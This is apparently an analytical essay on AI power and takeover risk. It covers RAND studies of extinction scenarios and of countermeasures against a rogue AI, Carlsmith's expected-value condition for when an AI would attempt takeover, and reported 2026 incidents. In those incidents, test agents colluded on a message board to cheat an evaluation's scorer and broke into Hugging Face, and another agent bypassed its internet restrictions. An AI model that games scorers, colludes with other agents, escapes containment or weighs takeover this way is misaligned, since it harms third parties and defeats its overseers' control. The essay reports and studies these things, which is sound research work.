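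*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is power over people in Dahl's sense, because the people would otherwise have kept their money. But Dahl's doubts about adding up different kinds of power apply here too, because we can't infer from an AI's success at raising donations how often it could talk a bank clerk into breaking the rules.

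### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the agents escaped OpenAI's control. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

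OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July. They had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this work, and 700 agents joined it.

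SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Defense One (2026) likewise reports that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to get the highest possible score. The investigators found no sign that hurting Hugging Face was the main aim.

The attack is hard to fit into Sohl-Dickstein's division between accidents caused by incoherent AI and catastrophes caused by AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal. For OpenAI, it was an accident. But the agents had pursued a wrong goal, a high score by any means, for days, and had worked together to do it. The result was a break-in at a company, far short of a catastrophe. Still, the agents evidently didn't need supercoherence to harm an organisation with no stake in their test.

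Large numbers of agents make such events more likely even if each agent seldom misbehaves. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰, or about 91%, and the others can then join in through a message board. Defense One quotes a company statement that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when a model runs with the software and instructions used for the public version of ChatGPT. A 100-fold drop would cut the chance of an attack from 91% to 2.4%, but with a million agents at least one attack would again be practically certain. To keep the risk from rising, the safeguards on each agent have to improve at least as fast as the number of agents grows.

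People contained the attack, but not quickly. According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings.

Both companies' investigations of the attack show how much defenders now rely on AI. Defense One reports that Hugging Face's engineers first tried OpenAI's tools, but safeguards against misuse blocked them. They then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, according to SC Media UK. Safeguards that stop attackers from using a model can also hinder defenders, because both need the same knowledge.

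Capacity to harm assumes that the other side has the best defence available to it, so the attack doesn't directly measure the agents' capacity. Better monitoring might have stopped them on the first day. But they weren't trying to do as much damage as possible, and agents with a more harmful goal could have done Hugging Face more damage. Cotra, quoted by Defense One, warned that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".

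### How people can stop current systems

The agents were skilled but had no computers of their own. Current AI systems need chips, electricity, cooling and buildings, and people make, install and repair almost all of these. Data centre operators can cut the power, close an agent's accounts or delete its files. Current systems are mostly in the position of the agent in the earlier example, which had 16 options while a person had an off switch.

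Developers used this power several times in 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

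These pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop their own systems. They are weaker evidence that developers could stop a system that resisted, because nothing in these accounts suggests that these models did. Developers also need to know when to stop a system, and OpenAI took a week to link the July attack to its own agents. The September incident happened only weeks after the August pause. A developer also cannot pause an open-weight model once other people have copies of it.

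Stopping a system can also hurt the people who depend on it, as in the earlier heating example. A hospital that used AI to schedule operations, for instance, would lose that service if the company switched the AI off.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain a system and coordinate better with governments. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, since the answer would shape how they dealt with other countries. In July, even the company running the agents took days to find out who was responsible.

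AI systems could also come to depend less on human labour. Researchers at RAND warn that a software update might one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, but see a danger in combining advanced AI with robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run the AI on their own hardware. Such robots could do the repairs that AI systems now need people to do.

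### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to, so the study covers capacity to harm, but only at the scale of extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

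The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population, so nuclear weapons didn't refute the hypothesis. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill about 99.99995%. The team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by secretly arranging the production of much more potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale.

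An AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

- a goal that led it to cause extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to keep its actions hidden;
- the ability to continue once there were too few people left to maintain it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Nothing published about the July agents suggests that they had the first, and no current system has the last. The persuasion experiments are relevant to the third, but keeping thousands of people quiet about a deadly project for years would be much harder than raising donations. Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, causing human extinction would require a lot of coherence, unlike a break-in or a dangerous leak.

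Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to find the last survivors. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on survivors hiding in remote places, but it doesn't show that an AI could take control in the first place. The RAND study's requirement that the AI manage without human help would still apply during the takeover.

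Extinction is also a very demanding definition of defeat. By the RAND study's standard, humanity would survive a war in which 99.99% of people died. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could lose power without dying out. He calls them domination, in which AI systems use illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which they take away people's ability to get food, form relationships and build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

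Not all power over people disempowers them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. In one respect, disenfranchisement would be easier to bring about than extinction, because an AI that ruled over people could have them run its power stations and wouldn't need to survive without them.

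### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

If a dangerous AI had copied itself to computers in many countries, switching off one data centre would not stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI can keep going without human maintenance and that it poses an imminent threat to government or to people on a large scale. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a region, which would cause much less damage if anyone knew where the AI was running.

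The most drastic measure humans could take against AI systems is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Nobody can know how well this would work without doing it. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have considerable protection like this. Each explosion would strongly affect an area of only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. The pulses could cut off electricity and communications for huge numbers of people. Other nuclear powers might also think a nuclear war had begun, and strike back.

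Vermeer points out that such an attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts people's efforts to survive. Suppose the two sides start out equally strong, and the pulses destroy 60% of what the AI needs but 80% of what people need to fight it. The AI keeps 40% of its strength and people keep 20%, so the attack leaves the AI twice as strong as people. This could happen if the AI's robots were protected or it had good backups.

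Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and many power and water systems depend on it. The internet also has no single off switch. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks pass traffic to each other and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disconnecting the busiest exchange points could slow an AI's spread, but other routes would remain open.

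A partial shutdown of the internet might harm people more than the AI. For example, the domain name system translates memorable names into the numerical addresses computers use. Without it, most people couldn't find a website, but an AI could store the addresses. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer, and organise this without the internet.

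Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while another would find it and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. A program with strict limits on its behaviour might lose to an opponent without any. But it could have far more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. If the defending program had ten times the computing power but its limits cut its effectiveness to a fifth, it would still be twice as strong.

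No option seems reliable, and Vermeer concludes that prevention and planning matter most. If governments had already agreed on what to do, they could respond together with many local measures instead of a single enormous one. He also suggests combining measures, such as a hunting program that might remove most copies of the AI and a limited internet shutdown that might stop the rest from spreading.

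Another approach is to make harm harder to cause. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from attack by a superintelligence. If this worked, it would help whether the AI had gone wrong by itself or was following a hostile state's orders. The measures in Scientific American (fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and earlier detection of new diseases) would also make people less vulnerable to both AI and each other.

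### Numbers and cleverness

Some writers nevertheless expect a sufficiently advanced AI to win a conflict. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems might defeat humanity even without being much more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that copying software is cheap and easy, so the number of capable AI systems could grow quickly. If they cooperated, they could take a great deal of power together. Suppose a company trains a model in a data centre that can run a million copies of it. As soon as training ends, the company has the equivalent of a million new workers who can work around the clock.

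Karnofsky argues that AI systems would have power to do things because they could do a huge amount of work, and that this would become power over people if the systems turned against them. But the systems would run on other people's computers, and most would be busy with other people's tasks. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, says that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. A million copies spending 0.1% of their effort on taking power would equal 1,000 full-time workers, and they would have to hide this work from everyone else. With a billion copies, the same share would equal a million workers.

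The July attack lends some support to Karnofsky's view, since more than half of the 1,200 agents joined it even though they were running in separate test environments. But they were all taking the same test. AI systems with different goals and owners might find it much harder to agree on a plan, especially on who should have power afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), put more weight on the quality of an AI's thinking. They argue that a superintelligence would find ways to win that people could not foresee. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move but can be fairly sure of losing. Their notion of power is close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power, the ability to steer events to outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable.

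Chess players start with equal pieces, however, and a beginner can beat the program if it starts with few enough. Grace sees no reason to assume that greater intelligence would overcome every disadvantage in money, allies, trust and legal rights. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and even a superintelligence probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. But she does expect greater intelligence to bring large advantages in contests where the slightly better side takes most of the prize.

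Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems strongest where people know least about the possible moves. In computer security, one unnoticed flaw can defeat an otherwise good defence. The argument is weaker where an attacker must build factories or move large amounts of material, because this takes time and people can see it happening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, makes proposals that are closer to preventing such a contest than to winning it. It calls for governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and finds the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on the other paths it considers.

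### Culture, tools and permission

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that greater capability doesn't automatically bring power, because somebody has to give an AI system access to money, machines or other people's computers. On this view, developers could keep making AI more capable without making it dangerous, as long as people limited what it could affect. The opening section defines power over the environment in almost the same way, and also distinguishes it from capability.

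But people often have good reasons to give such access. Bales and colleagues note that militaries might let AI systems control drones because the systems were good at it. In July, the agents also gained access that nobody had granted them. An agent that is connected to a network and skilled at hacking can take control of other computers, even though capability doesn't automatically bring control over a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is therefore most useful as a reason to strengthen the barriers between the two.

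Grace and the writer David Chapman doubt that individual intelligence made humans powerful. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that people have shared and accumulated over generations, and from institutions that let them work together. Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the dramatic growth in their power during the Industrial Revolution was almost certainly not due to any rise in innate intelligence.

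If this is right, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person probably couldn't outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, worked on it. Grace adds that people will have AI tools of their own. An AI agent that makes art much faster than a person did in 2015 may be barely faster than a person using the latest software.

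She also thinks that the usual argument for AI takeover proves too much, since it would also apply to corporations. Corporations can do things no individual can, and their goals differ somewhat from people's. They cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate, and that no corporation can copy its best employee a million times. Grace accepts that such answers may exist, but says the argument for AI risk should then include them.

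The strongest reply to Grace and Chapman is that AI systems can inherit human culture too. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing begins with much of what people took thousands of years to learn. Some minimum of intelligence must also be necessary, since chimpanzees have had as much time as humans and have not built a steam engine. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. The July message board was a small example of this. Agents that had worked out part of a cheat could pass it on to hundreds of others within hours.

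Culture is therefore a good argument against one brilliant machine taking over the world, but not against a large group of machines that share what they learn. Such a group would still lack some things that people have, such as the unwritten knowledge in factories, and the rights, jobs and public trust that depend on how others treat you. Grace concludes that extinction from AI is a reasonable concern, but she sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

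### How easy takeover would have to be

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments depend heavily on takeover being easy. In the essay that lists execution coherence as a condition for takeover, he also asks when an AI would have good reason to try. In a simplified form, it should try if

pS + (1 − p)F − I > B

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is the value it places on having taken over, and F is the value it places on trying and failing. I is how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. If S is 100, F is 0, B is 60 and I is 20, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it had no objection to the methods, the threshold would fall to 60%.

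Even a tiny benefit could motivate an AI to take over the world if it were almost certain to succeed and had to give up nothing to do so. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to make sure that it has done so. This is plausible only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. A person who wanted to make a paperclip and spend the week with her family would not leave home for a month to conquer the world, even if conquest would let her check the paperclip more carefully. The AI might also dislike the world it would control after a takeover, for instance if a nuclear war had damaged it.

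If an AI could take over easily, there would usually be many ways to do it, so the AI's objections to particular actions would protect humans less. An AI that refuses to kill will not take over if the only route involves killing people, but if there are a hundred routes, it may find one that its rules don't cover. An AI with a single difficult route would have a low chance of success and would probably have to do something it objected to.

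Carlsmith uses "power" in his usual sense, to mean whatever helps with many different goals, but his calculation depends on how much of it the AI already has compared with everyone else. By this calculation, people can make a takeover less attractive through better security, which lowers p, by training the AI to refuse harmful methods, which raises I, and by giving it a satisfactory peaceful role, which raises B. None of these measures works against an AI that could take over with certainty, in a way it found entirely acceptable, and gain even slightly by doing so.

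The calculation assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well. With a threshold of 80%, an AI that estimated its chance of success at 90% would try to take over even if the real chance was 10%. Humans would stop it nine times out of ten, but a failed attempt could still kill many people.
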